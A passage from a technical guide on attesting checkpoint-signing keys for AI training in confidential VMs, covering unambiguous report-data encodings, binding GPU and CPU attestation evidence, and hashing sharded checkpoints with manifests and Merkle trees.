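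A label can't help if any program in the VM copies a caller's bytes directly into the report data. An attestation service can easily make this mistake by accepting a 64-byte nonce from the caller and returning a report that contains it. An attacker can then create a key outside the VM, write a correct record for it, label included, and send the record's SHA-512 hash as the nonce. The resulting report falsely attests the attacker's key. Every program that can request reports should therefore hash the caller's input together with the program's own label and put the result in the report data.

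Four more fields belong in the record besides the key:

- A format version lets developers change the record later without old software misreading it.
- An algorithm identifier ties the key to one signature scheme.
- A run identifier groups the keys of one training run.
- A nonce gives freshness, as in the third layout.

AMD's report already contains a random report ID, which is similar to a run identifier. The firmware generates one for each VM and puts it in every report the VM requests, so a verifier can tell whether two reports came from the same VM. But the example job uses 16 VMs, and a VM that replaces a failed one will have a new report ID. A single run identifier covers all of these VMs, but it is only as reliable as the code that writes it. If the signer copies the identifier from a file that the host supplies, a dishonest developer can give two runs the same one.

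### An encoding with only one reading

The signer has to turn the record into bytes before hashing it, and joining the fields end to end is unsafe. If a record consists of a run's name followed by an attempt number, attempt 12 of "run-7" and attempt 2 of "run-71" both become "run-712". The two records have the same hash, so a report for one passes as a report for the other.

An attacker can do more with this flaw than confuse two runs. Suppose the signer hashes K || n, where K is a 32-byte Ed25519 key, and accepts a nonce n of any length from the caller. Suppose also that the verifier accepts RSA keys. An RSA public key is essentially a large number N, the product of two primes p and q, and anyone who knows the primes can sign. The attacker can proceed as follows:

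1. Receive the nonce n from the verifier.
2. Read K as a number, pick a random 1,024-bit prime p, and let q be the first prime above K·2^1792 / p. The product N = p·q is then a 256-byte number whose first 32 bytes are K. Call the other 224 bytes L.
3. Send L || n to the signer as if it were the nonce. The signer hashes K || L || n and requests a report.
4. Give the verifier the report, with N as the public key.

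The verifier hashes N || n, which is the same byte string as K || L || n. The hashes match, the nonce is the verifier's own and the report is genuine, so the verifier accepts an RSA key that the attacker generated outside the VM. A fixed nonce length would have prevented this. So would an algorithm identifier, because the signer would have written "Ed25519" where the verifier expected RSA.

Writing each field's length in front of it ensures that a sequence of bytes can come from only one record, because a reader who starts at the beginning always knows where the current field ends. For example, the fields "run-7" and "12" become 5, "run-7", 2, "12", while "run-71" and "2" become 6, "run-71", 1, "2".

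Formats such as JSON mark the boundaries between fields, but they allow the same record to be written in many ways. Two programs may order fields, add spaces or escape characters differently, and each difference changes the hash. Inconsistent field names have the same effect. Microsoft's description of attestation on Azure names a field user_data in a table but user-data in the example below it. A verifier who rebuilt the text from the table would get a different hash from one who used the example.

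It is safer for the developer to publish the exact bytes, which the verifier hashes before parsing. The parser should reject a record with a duplicate field, because some parsers keep the first value and others the last.

### A worked example

The Ed25519 standard publishes this public key for testing:

```
d75a9801 82b10ab7 d54bfed3 c964073a
0ee172f3 daa62325 af021a68 f707511a
```

The standard prints the private half as well, so the key is suitable only for experiments. For the padded-hash layout, a signer could hash these 32 bytes directly or hash a text form of the key. RFC 8037, an internet standard for writing such keys in JSON, gives the text form as 79 characters without spaces:

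```
{"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"11qYAYKxCrfVS_7TyWQHOg7hcvPapiMlrwIaaPcHURo"}
```

Here x is the key in a compact text encoding. The fields are in alphabetical order, which a companion standard requires so that everyone hashes the same characters. RFC 8037 also gives the SHA-256 digest, and with 32 zero bytes after it the report data are

```
90facafe a9b15566 98540f70 c0117a22
ea37bd5c f3ed3c47 093c1707 282b4b89
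00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000
```

This value binds the algorithm as well as the key, because "Ed25519" is part of the text. To bind the rest of the context, the signer can hash a record like the following, in which each field starts with its two-byte length. Lengths and single bytes are in hexadecimal.

| Bytes | Field | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
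| 0–27 | Purpose label | 00 1a | example.org/checkpoint-key |
| 28–30 | Format version | 00 01 | the byte 01 |
| 31–39 | Algorithm | 00 07 | Ed25519 |
| 40–73 | Public key | 00 20 | the 32 bytes of the test key |
| 74–83 | Run identifier | 00 08 | run-0042 |
| 84–117 | Nonce | 00 20 | the bytes 00, 01, 02 and so on up to 1f |

The label starts with a domain name so that two organisations don't choose the same one by accident. A real nonce would be random. This Python program builds the record and computes the 64 bytes of report data, D. The check on its fourth line uses the published digest to catch a mistyped key.

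```
import hashlib, base64
K = bytes.fromhex("d75a980182b10ab7d54bfed3c964073a0ee172f3daa62325af021a68f707511a")
x = base64.urlsafe_b64encode(K).decode().rstrip("=")
assert hashlib.sha256(('{"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"%s"}' % x).encode()).hexdigest()[:8] == "90facafe"

fields = [b"example.org/checkpoint-key", b"\x01", b"Ed25519", K, b"run-0042", bytes(range(32))]
R = b"".join(len(f).to_bytes(2, "big") + f for f in fields)
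D = hashlib.sha512(R).digest()
print(len(R), D.hex())
```

It prints 118, the length of the record, and then D as 128 hexadecimal digits. The signer passes D to the processor unchanged. In an SEV-SNP report, Google's open-source parser reads the report data from bytes 0x50 up to but not including 0x90, as Debian's *abi.go* shows, so in Python the verifier checks that report[0x50:0x90] == D. For a version 4 TDX quote, the check is quote[568:632] == D.

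### Fields that the host fills at launch

Context can also go outside the report data. AMD and Intel both provide fields that whoever starts the VM can fill, and the processor signs these too.

| Field | Size | Who sets it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report data (both) | 64 bytes | Software in the VM | At each request for a report |
| HOST_DATA (SEV-SNP) | 32 bytes | The hypervisor | At launch |
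| FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID (SEV-SNP) | 16 bytes each | Whoever prepares the launch | At launch |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG (TDX) | 48 bytes each | Whoever creates the VM | At creation |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 (TDX) | 48 bytes each | Software in the VM, by adding to them | While the VM runs |

HOST_DATA can't hold the checkpoint signing key's hash, because the key doesn't exist until the VM has started. It suits information the developer knows in advance, such as the job's configuration. For example, Kata, the container software underneath Contrast, puts the hash of Contrast's policy file in HOST_DATA, and the hash then appears in every report from that VM. Intel intends its three fields for similar purposes. MRCONFIGID is for the configuration of the operating system or runtime, MROWNER identifies the owner, and MROWNERCONFIG is for settings specific to the workload.

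An untrusted host writes these values, so the signature on them proves only that the host supplied them at launch. For checkpoint signing, the measured code should request a report on itself, hash the configuration file it received, and stop if the hash differs from HOST_DATA in the report. Otherwise, a developer could put the hash of an approved configuration in the field and give the job a different file. The check also lets one approved image serve many jobs, because the verifier can see which configuration each job used without a new launch measurement.

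AMD also lets a report identify who approved a launch. The host can supply a signed ID block containing the expected launch measurement and policy, and the Secure Processor won't start a VM that doesn't match. The report then contains a hash of the public key that signed the block. Contrast's developers fixed the signature at (2, 1) and computed the public key for which it is valid, so that users wouldn't have to trust a private key held by the developers. Nobody knows the corresponding private key, and the hash in the report depends only on the expected measurement and the policy.

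These fields are hard to use on a rented machine. *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, a comparison by the security company enclaive, found that none of the three clouds fills HOST_DATA and that only Azure uses the family and image IDs. Developers on these clouds have to put the configuration's hash in the record instead.

### Azure's indirect report data

On AWS and Google Cloud, according to enclaive, the customer's software can choose the report data. Azure puts a layer of its own in between. A Microsoft program called the paravisor runs inside the confidential VM, beneath the customer's operating system, and provides its virtual TPM. It also requests the reports. A signer that wants a report for its 64-byte value D goes through the vTPM:

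1. The signer writes D to a numbered storage slot in the vTPM, 0x01400002.
2. The paravisor builds a JSON text that contains D, two public keys belonging to the vTPM and some settings of the VM.
3. The paravisor hashes the text and requests a report with the hash as its report data.
4. The signer reads the report and the JSON text from another slot, 0x01400001.

The verifier has one more hash to check, because it must hash the JSON text and compare the result with the report data before it finds D in the text and recomputes D from the record. The second slot is easy to misuse because it contains a report from boot time even if nobody has written to the first. In December 2025, hyperfinitism (2025) proposed a change to the tool snpguest and pointed out that on Azure the tool read only this boot-time report. A signer that relied on the tool would publish a genuine report that isn't bound to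 its key.

enclaive describes the report data on Azure as random data that the host generates, with only half the field in use. That doesn't fit Microsoft's description, in which the paravisor works inside the VM and the bytes are a hash. Microsoft's format allows SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, and a SHA-256 digest would explain the half-empty field.

The launch measurement matters more than the extra hash. On Azure the hardware report covers the virtual firmware and the paravisor, but not the customer's operating system or anything that runs on it, so two customers with the same firmware and paravisor would have the same measurement. The presence of D in the JSON text therefore shows only that some software in a VM with Microsoft's paravisor put it there. The VMPL number doesn't identify the signer either, because it belongs to the paravisor's request.

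To identify the training code, the verifier also needs a quote from the vTPM. The quote lists the vTPM's registers, which, like Intel's RTMRs, accumulate measurements of the operating system as it boots. The vTPM signs the quote with a key whose public half is in the JSON text beside D, so the verifier can tell that the registers and D came from the same VM. Lib.rs, a catalogue of Rust software, describes an Azure library that also uses the quote to establish freshness, by putting the verifier's nonce in it.

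The developer has to keep other programs from writing to the first slot, just as the signer on other machines has to cut off access to the report interface.

Azure's TDX machines work similarly. Their report data is a hash of the data block that contains the vTPM's key, and the signed quote comes from a web service that Azure provides to its VMs, according to Docs.rs' *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*. On both kinds of machine, the verifier depends on Microsoft's paravisor to copy D accurately and keep the vTPM's keys secret. This gives weaker assurance than a machine where the signer makes its own request, but stronger assurance than an ordinary cloud host.

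### Attempts at a standard

No common format yet exists for these records. The closest proposal is an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It defines a "key binding claim" that contains the kind of key, the key or its hash, a session identifier and the key's intended use. The claim is meant to prevent attackers from substituting their own key for an attested one or combining evidence from different sessions.

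Those parts correspond roughly to the algorithm identifier, the key, the run identifier and the purpose label. But the draft defines only two uses, delivering keys to a VM and agreeing on a shared key. It doesn't cover signing, although later specifications may add uses. The draft also advises against relying on one claim across several sessions. That makes sense for a connection that lasts an hour, but verifiers must be able to check a checkpoint signing key for years after its run ends.

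The claim also goes into an attestation result, the verdict a verifier issues after checking a report, and doesn't specify the 64 bytes in the report itself. Xia and colleagues leave the encoding of the key and the choice of hash to each deployment, and their section on how particular protocols should carry the claim is still a placeholder. As a result, two developers could both follow the draft and be unable to check each other's reports.

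The draft will expire on 30 October 2026 unless its authors renew or replace it. They mention other IETF work that ties attestation to TLS connections and to certificate requests. Attestation in certificate requests looks like the better fit for checkpoint signing, because a certificate can state that a key is for signing and can stay valid for years. A certificate authority would check the report once and then certify the key, but verifiers who relied on the certificate alone would have to trust the authority's check.

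## Tying the GPUs' evidence to the same key

The CPU's attestation report contains nothing about the GPUs. A developer can publish the GPUs' own signed reports alongside it, but genuine reports from both don't show that the chips ever worked together. A developer who trained on GPUs outside confidential mode, where the host can read and change their memory, could rent one confidential GPU from a cloud provider for an hour and publish its report instead.

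### The GPU's certificates and report

NVIDIA has published little detail about its confidential GPUs, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the H100's design together from the open parts of the driver, intercepted library calls and NVIDIA's patents. The signatures form a chain much like the CPU's:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each GPU, and its certificate authority signs a certificate for the device.
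2. When the GPU starts, it mixes the burned-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The device identity key signs the certificate for this second key.
3. On request, the GPU produces a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

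Since the attestation key depends on the firmware, a GPU with altered firmware should have a key that doesn't match the old certificate.

A verifier needs five certificates to follow the chain. The GPU supplies the two for its own keys, and the driver supplies the three above them, including NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, and compares the measurements in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

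Software in the VM can influence very little of the GPU's attestation report. The GPU uses SPDM, an industry protocol for querying devices. An SPDM request for signed measurements has room for a 32-byte nonce but no free field like the CPU's 64 bytes, and the GPU writes everything in the reply. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport*, which documents the data structure for fetching reports, also lists a 32-byte nonce as the only field for the caller's data. The GPU's signature covers the nonce, but the GPU doesn't interpret it, so the nonce can be a SHA-256 digest instead of a random number.

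### Using the key's hash as the GPU's nonce

One way to join the reports is for the signer to compute

n = SHA-256(label, K)

and request a report from each GPU with n as the nonce. K is the public half of the checkpoint signing key, and the label marks the value as a GPU nonce, under the same encoding rules as the report data. The verifier recomputes n and compares it with the nonce in each GPU report. Nobody could have predicted K, so a GPU report that contains n can't be older than the key. This stops a developer from reusing a report from last month or from another run.

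Deriving the nonce n from K doesn't stop a developer from using a GPU in another machine. K is public, so anyone can compute n and ask any confidential GPU for a report that contains it. The developer starts the approved VM on machine A, reads K from the evidence that the VM publishes, requests a report with nonce n from a rented H100 in machine B, and presents that report with A's CPU report. All the signatures verify and the nonce matches, but nothing that the VM on A signed identifies the GPU.

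### Putting the GPU evidence in the CPU's report data

The signer can also make the link in the other direction by collecting the GPU reports first, hashing them, and including the digest in the record whose hash becomes the report data. The developer can't add B's report afterwards, because its digest isn't in A's record and the host can't change the report data.

B's report can now be included only if the code in A's VM accepts it, so the verifier has to know where that code gets its GPU reports. Intel (2026) notes in its attestation service documentation that the GPU and its driver may be on a local or remote server. A program that accepts GPU evidence from a file or a network address would hash B's report just as it would a local one. The measured code should therefore request reports only through its own driver.

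Even then, the request travels over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, which the host controls, so the host could forward it to machine B. Forwarding the training work as well would do little harm, because a genuine GPU would do the work, and the driver and the GPU encrypt or sign most of their traffic with session keys that they agree on at the start. The danger is that the host sends the report request to B and the work to a tampered device in A. To prevent this, the driver must check that the GPU that signed the report also holds the session keys. A reviewer of the measured code should look for that check.

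The digest also doesn't guarantee that the GPU reports are fresh. If the signer always sends the same nonce, the host can replay an old report.

### Doing both, in order

Each method covers a gap in the other, so the signer should use both. The order follows from what depends on what:

1. The signer creates the key pair and computes n.
2. It requests a report with nonce n from each GPU through the VM's own driver.
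3. It checks the GPU reports, and stops if any GPU isn't in confidential mode.
4. It hashes the GPU reports in a fixed order and adds the digest to the record that contains K.
5. It puts the record's hash in the report data and requests the CPU report.

The verifier can then confirm from the files alone that the GPU reports are newer than the key and that the VM attested to exactly those reports.

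This order conflicts with the boot sequence described earlier, in which the signer requests the CPU report before the VM has mounted a disk or connected to a network. Getting the GPU reports by then requires putting the GPU driver in the initial ramdisk, which makes the ramdisk larger but also brings the driver under the launch measurement. Alternatively, the signer can request the CPU report at boot as before and, once the driver has loaded, sign the digest of the GPU reports with the checkpoint signing key. This link is nearly as good because the CPU report already attests the key, but someone who steals the key can sign a substitute set of GPU reports, whereas nobody can alter the report data.

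Neither version protects against a compromised kernel, because a signer at VMPL0 relies on the operating system to fetch the GPU reports, as it does for the weights. An attacker who controls the operating system can pass on B's reports with the correct nonce, and the signer can't detect that the GPUs are elsewhere. The GPU evidence is therefore only as reliable as the kernel and driver, even when they can't access the key.

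Both links also fail if the attacker can forge CPU reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that taps a server's memory bus and used it to extract the certification key of an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With that key they could sign TDX quotes containing any report data they chose. They then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran two applications outside any protected hardware while passing NVIDIA's attestation. *Proof of Cloud* addresses the related problem of valid evidence that comes from different machines. It links a TDX quote to the physical machine's TPM, which helps establish where the VM ran, but a verifier would need a similar link for each GPU.

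### GPUs that change during the run

The reports describe the GPUs at the moment the signer collected the evidence. According to Gu and colleagues, the host can detach a GPU, reattach it or assign it to another VM. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers for combined CPU and GPU results. It assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed for the VM's whole life and requires the system to block anyone from adding a GPU while the VM runs.

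Their rule is reasonable for a service that runs for hours, but in a month-long run with 128 GPUs, some will probably fail. When the operator replaces a GPU without restarting the VM, the signer should stop signing checkpoints until it has a report from the new GPU. It can use SHA-256(label, K, c) as the nonce, where c is the digest of the latest checkpoint. Since c didn't exist before that checkpoint, the report must have been made after it. The signer then signs the report with the checkpoint signing key, so a verifier can see which GPUs were in use for each part of the run.

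### SecretVM's layout

SecretVM, a confidential VM service from the blockchain project Secret Network, uses a simpler layout. The first 32 bytes of report data contain the SHA-256 hash of the VM's TLS certificate. On machines with GPUs, the other 32 bytes contain the nonce from the GPU report. Secret Network's *How it Works* sets out the checks that its verification software makes:

1. The hash of the certificate that the server presents matches the first half of the report data.
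2. The CPU report's signature leads back to Intel or AMD, and the TCB version and revocation lists are in order.
3. NVIDIA's attestation service approves the GPU evidence, and the GPU nonce matches the second half of the report data.
4. The configuration file that defines the containers reproduces the measurement in the CPU report.
5. The measurements match a known version in SecretVM's registry.

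The CPU report in this layout contains the GPU's nonce but no digest of the GPU evidence. An operator could read the nonce from the CPU report, send it to a GPU in another machine and get a matching report. The operator can't swap that report in on the way to the verifier, because the verifier fetches the GPU report over TLS from a web server inside the VM, and the CPU report authenticates that server's certificate.

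A verifier may have to check a checkpoint years after the VM shut down, using only archived files. The TLS connection is gone by then, and the verifier can't tell from the files whether the GPU report came from the VM or from someone who read the nonce later. If a developer adapts this layout by putting the hash of the checkpoint signing key in the first half, the signer should therefore also sign the GPU report. Both halves are full, which leaves no room for a verifier's nonce. The VM makes a new certificate each time it starts, but this shows only that the CPU report is no older than the last start.

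### A test on Google Cloud

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes an assessment of TDX with H100 GPUs on early-access Google Cloud machines. Intel's combined CPU and GPU attestation didn't work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the testers joined the two themselves. A client sent a nonce to a server in the confidential VM. The server created an Ed25519 key pair and a certificate, and returned a TDX quote whose report data contained the nonce and the certificate's hash. After checking the quote, the client connected over HTTPS, confirmed that the server presented the same certificate, and asked for the GPU's attestation. The server then chose a second nonce, confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in development mode, and returned a signed token for the client to validate with NVIDIA's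 service.

The second nonce wasn't in the quote, and the client hadn't chosen it, so only the HTTPS session and the server's code connected the CPU evidence to the GPU evidence. This was enough for the client in the test, which then uploaded its workload through the same server, but a later checkpoint verifier would have even less to check than with SecretVM's layout.

CENSUS found that the attestation steps generally worked as intended. Its most important finding for checkpoint signing is that the GPU's measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads but don't show that the driver itself is genuine. A malicious driver could interfere with the setup of the encrypted session, so the VM has to verify the driver as part of its own measured software, for example by loading it from a disk image whose hash is in the measured boot files.

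The testers also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the published measurement, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module. They could reproduce the measurement of Google's virtual firmware with Google's tool, but the firmware's source code wasn't public. They reported a bug in Intel's attestation service and warned clients to compare its verdicts with the original quote. The VM's kernel crashed when they used a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified. They also couldn't divide the GPU into isolated parts, and didn't establish why. The assessment is evidence that the parts work together, but not that they resist substitution of a GPU report from another machine, because none of the listed findings concerns such a report.

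### Eight GPUs and their switches

Each machine in the example job has eight GPUs. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200 systems, the GPUs exchange data over direct links called NVLink, through four switch chips. The switches can also alter data, so the evidence has to include them. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential VM. NVIDIA's verification software attests the GPUs, then the switches, and then checks that the devices are connected as expected. The signer should hash all 12 reports, which makes 192 for the whole job.

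Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall verdict with details for each GPU. In Intel's sample output, the GPUs share one nonce but have different device identifiers. A verifier needs to compare those identifiers, because one genuine report copied eight times would have the right nonce every time. The whole job should have 128 different GPUs, not counting replacements.

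Protected PCIe leaves data on NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. In ordinary confidential mode, the GPUs have to encrypt everything they send over NVLink, which can slow them down, according to the documentation of the *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*. A reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data, but adds that equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to obtain.

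For checkpoint signing, tampering is a bigger worry than eavesdropping. Someone who changed gradients in transit between GPUs would change the weights, and every attestation report would still be valid. Gu and colleagues expected the next GPU generation, Blackwell, to encrypt NVLink traffic.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. It has an optional field for stating whether all components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". But the draft's trust model assumes GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink, and a training job on eight GPUs normally shares gradients or parts of the model that way.

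## Computing one digest for a checkpoint split over many files

The example job saves each checkpoint as 128 files, one from each GPU. The signer needs a rule that turns them all into one value, called the checkpoint root, and the verifier has to apply the same rule and get the same value.

Joining the files end to end and hashing the result leaves too much undefined:

- **Order.** Sorted as text, "rank-10" comes before "rank-2". Sorted as numbers, it comes after.
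- **Names and boundaries.** Moving the last gigabyte of one file to the start of the next doesn't change the joined bytes. Neither does renaming a file, as long as the order stays the same.
- **Metadata.** Packing the directory into an archive keeps the names, but most archives also store modification times, so a fresh copy of the same files can get a new digest.
- **Serialisation.** PyTorch's standard save function writes a zip archive with an internal folder named after the output file. Saving one model as a.pt and as b.pt therefore gives two different digests.
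- **The split.** If the job resumes on 64 GPUs and saves at once, the weights are identical but every file is different.

### One hash over all the bytes

A sequential hash fixes the order of the files and runs once over everything:

c = H(name₁ || length₁ || file₁ || name₂ || length₂ || file₂ || …)

Each name needs its own length in front of it, as in the record for the report data.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. The training nodes broadcast a SHA-256 checksum with each checkpoint. The inference workers download the checkpoint in pieces, reassemble it and compare checksums. The checksum covers the reassembled checkpoint, so the number of pieces doesn't affect it. A mismatch doesn't show which piece was bad, so the worker discards the whole checkpoint and tries the next one. That works when new checkpoints keep arriving,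 but an auditor with a 700 GB archive would want to know which file to download again.

The other drawback is speed. SHA-256 can't process a 64-byte block until it has finished the previous one, so extra cores don't help. The 16 machines in the example job could keep their data local and pass only the hash's 32-byte running state from one to the next, but they would still have to hash one at a time.

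### A manifest of file digests

A manifest is a list of files with a digest for each. The signer hashes every file separately, sorts the entries by name, encodes the list in a fixed way and hashes the encoded list:

c = H(encode((name₁, length₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, length₂, H(file₂)), …))

This is close to the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation announced in June 2025. The signature covers the entire list, so one signature protects weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together (OpenSSF, 2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a blog post on the project behind the format, explains that signing each file separately isn't enough because users can mix files from different versions. If a training run saved 720 checkpoints of 128 separately signed files each, an attacker could combine files from different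 checkpoints, and every signature would still be valid.

Red Hat also objects to signing the whole model as a single block of data, partly because checking the signature means loading the whole model into memory. The hash doesn't require that, since it can be computed by reading a file a little at a time. The main drawback is that a verifier has to read the whole model even to check one part. Red Hat also complains that any small change means signing the whole model again, but this hardly matters during training, since nearly every weight changes between saves.

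*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests using a single hash for small models, one per file for larger ones, and one per portion of a file for extremely large ones. It also suggests computing a root hash of the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single digest.

According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, the OMS library hashes whole files by default but can instead hash them in 1 GB pieces. Smaller pieces make the manifest longer. In February 2025, library contributor spencerschrock reported in *change default shard size to 1GB* that raising the size from about 1 MB had cut the manifest by 99.9% and made hashing 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model. With 1 GB pieces, the example checkpoint's manifest has 768 entries, six for each GPU's file, compared with about 700,000 with 1 MB pieces.

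One of the library's formats computes a root by joining the file digests in alphabetical order of file name and hashing the result. The hash doesn't include the names, so renaming files without changing their order gives the same root. The names appear elsewhere in the signed data, but a document that contains only the root doesn't cover them. Hashing the whole encoded manifest, as in the formula above, covers the names as well.

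The signer and the verifier must also exclude the same files, since a checkpoint directory may contain logs and temporary files. IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models tell users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files, and the verification command skips the version-control files. The list of exclusions needs careful review, because if it includes a Python file that the loading program runs, an attacker can change the model's behaviour without changing the root.

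The library can sign with an ordinary private key or through PKCS #11, a standard interface to keys held in a separate device, so it could work with a key in a confidential VM. But Red Hat describes the verification material in the signature file as a public key, a certificate chain or an entry in Sigstore's public log, so the standard tool would check the signature against the key but would not check the key's attestation report. The developer would have to publish that report alongside the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI lists confidential computing among the technologies that model signing has yet to integrate.

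### A Merkle tree

To check one entry in a manifest, a verifier needs the entire manifest. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hashes by combining digests in pairs until one is left. RFC Editor's *RFC 9162*, the standard for public logs of web certificates, gives a definition that suits checkpoints as well. For a list of n data chunks d₀ to dₙ₋₁, the root R is

R(d₀) = H(0x00 || d₀) when there is one chunk, and otherwise

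R(d₀ … dₙ₋₁) = H(0x01 || R(d₀ … dₖ₋₁) || R(dₖ … dₙ₋₁))

where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The hashes of single chunks are the leaves, and the hashes that combine two others are the inner nodes. In Python:

```
from hashlib import sha256

def root(d):
    n = len(d)
    if n == 1:
        return sha256(b"\x00" + d[0]).digest()
    k = 1 << ((n - 1).bit_length() - 1)
    return sha256(b"\x01" + root(d[:k]) + root(d[k:])).digest()
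```

Suppose a developer wants to prove that d₃ is one of the seven chunks in a tree. The developer sends d₃ and three hashes: the leaf for d₂, the node that covers d₀ and d₁, and the node that covers d₄ to d₆. The verifier hashes d₃ with the prefix 0x00, then combines the result with the leaf for d₂, then with the node for d₀ and d₁, and finally with the node for d₄ to d₆. If the final hash equals the signed root, d₃ was in the tree.

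The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a leaf as an inner node. Suppose a tree has one leaf per tensor (a named array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) and no prefixes, and a dishonest developer wants to show an auditor a tensor x that was never in the model. The developer picks any other data y and stores the 64 bytes H(x) || H(y) in the checkpoint as a tensor of sixteen four-byte numbers. The leaf for that tensor is H(H(x) || H(y)), the same hash as an inner node above x and y. The developer can then hand over x, with H(y) as the first hash in the proof, and the check succeeds. With prefixes, the hash inputs for the leaf and the node start with different bytes, so their hashes differ. The signer should also sign the number of chunks, which fixes the shape of the tree.

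*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that a model's owner has outsourced, includes each chunk's position in its leaf hash: H(0 || X₀), H(1 || X₁) and so on. The path through the tree already determines a chunk's position, but the numbering adds little computation and makes it harder to mix up chunks. The numbering alone doesn't distinguish leaves from inner nodes, so the prefixes are still needed.

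A tree also lets a verifier test random chunks. In *PoGO* (2025), a design for a blockchain whose miners train a model, a miner publishes the root of the updated weights and later has to produce a randomly chosen leaf with its path. For the example checkpoint, a verifier that tests 300 random chunks of 1 MB reads 300 MB instead of 700 GB. If 1% of the chunks are missing or altered, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%. If only one chunk is altered, the chance is about 0.04%. Sampling therefore works well for checking that a developer still has an old checkpoint, but it is unlikely to catch a small, deliberate change.

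The tree doesn't have to be binary at every level. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) recommends a binary tree when a verifier will check only a few items that nobody can predict, because it keeps the proofs short. The paper notes that a single level would in principle be enough for a complete check, and a manifest is essentially a one-level tree. A good combination is to give each GPU's file its own binary tree and list the 128 roots in a short manifest.

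### Surviving a new split

Manifests and trees over file chunks both depend on how the checkpoint is split into files. To get the same root hash whether the checkpoint was saved from 128 GPUs or 64, the signer has to hash tensors instead of files.

Using one leaf per tensor is awkward in a large job, because a single GPU often holds only a slice of each tensor. The signer can instead divide every tensor into blocks of a fixed shape. For example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 two-byte numbers divides into 64 blocks of 1,024 by 1,024, each about 2 MB. If eight GPUs hold 1,024 columns each, each GPU hashes eight whole blocks. If four GPUs hold 2,048 columns each, each GPU hashes 16, and the 64 leaves are the same. A split among three GPUs would cut through some blocks, so the GPUs would have to exchange data before hashing.

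Each leaf should cover the tensor's name, number type and shape, and the block's position, as well as the numbers:

leaf = H(0x00 || name || type || shape || position || values)

If the leaf hashes didn't cover tensor names, an attacker could rename a tensor so that the loading program doesn't find it and fills that layer with random numbers. The signer then sorts the leaves by name and position and builds the tree.

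A tensor tree covers only tensors, so deleting the model's configuration file wouldn't change the root, but in Red Hat's demonstration, deleting that file makes OMS verification fail. Some checkpoint files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it, and a tensor tree wouldn't cover that code. A developer who uses a tensor tree should store the weights in a format that holds only data and list the remaining files in a manifest.

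OMS has no tensor tree yet. Sigstore's documentation mentions that future releases could hash individual tensors or slices to process very large models faster.

| | Sequential hash | Manifest | Tree over file chunks | Tree over tensor blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in parallel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check one GPU's file | Needs all 700 GB | Needs the file and the manifest | Needs the file and a short proof | Needs the file, a proof and software that reads tensors |
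| Prove one tensor | Needs all 700 GB | Needs every file with a part of it | Needs the chunks that contain it and the headers that locate it | Needs its blocks and a short proof |
| Same root after a new split | Only if the software first reassembles the same bytes | No | No | Yes, if the cuts follow the blocks |

### Time and proof length in the example job

Sigstore's documentation says hashing is expected to be the slowest part of signing but gives no speed. The figures below again assume that one core computes SHA-256 at 2 GB per second.

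| Who hashes | Data per core | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One core for the whole job | 700 GB | 350 seconds |
| One core on each of 16 machines | 43.75 GB | 22 seconds |
| One core for each of 128 GPUs | 5.5 GB | 2.7 seconds |

The total work is the same in each case, about 350 seconds of one core's time per hour, spread over the whole job. Hashing the 140 GB of finished weights after a download takes 70 seconds on one core or about 9 seconds on eight. Hashing 700,000 inner nodes of a tree adds well under a second. These times assume the data is already in memory. Reading it from a disk or a network may well take longer than hashing it.

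With chunks of 1 MB, the checkpoint has 700,000 leaves and the tree has 20 levels above them, since 700,000 is between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰. A proof for one chunk is at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. With chunks of 1 GB, there are 700 leaves and a proof is at most 320 bytes, but a verifier has to hash a whole gigabyte to check a single number. Smaller chunks look better here, even if the developer stores all the leaves, which take up 22 MB per checkpoint.

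### Hashing before the write

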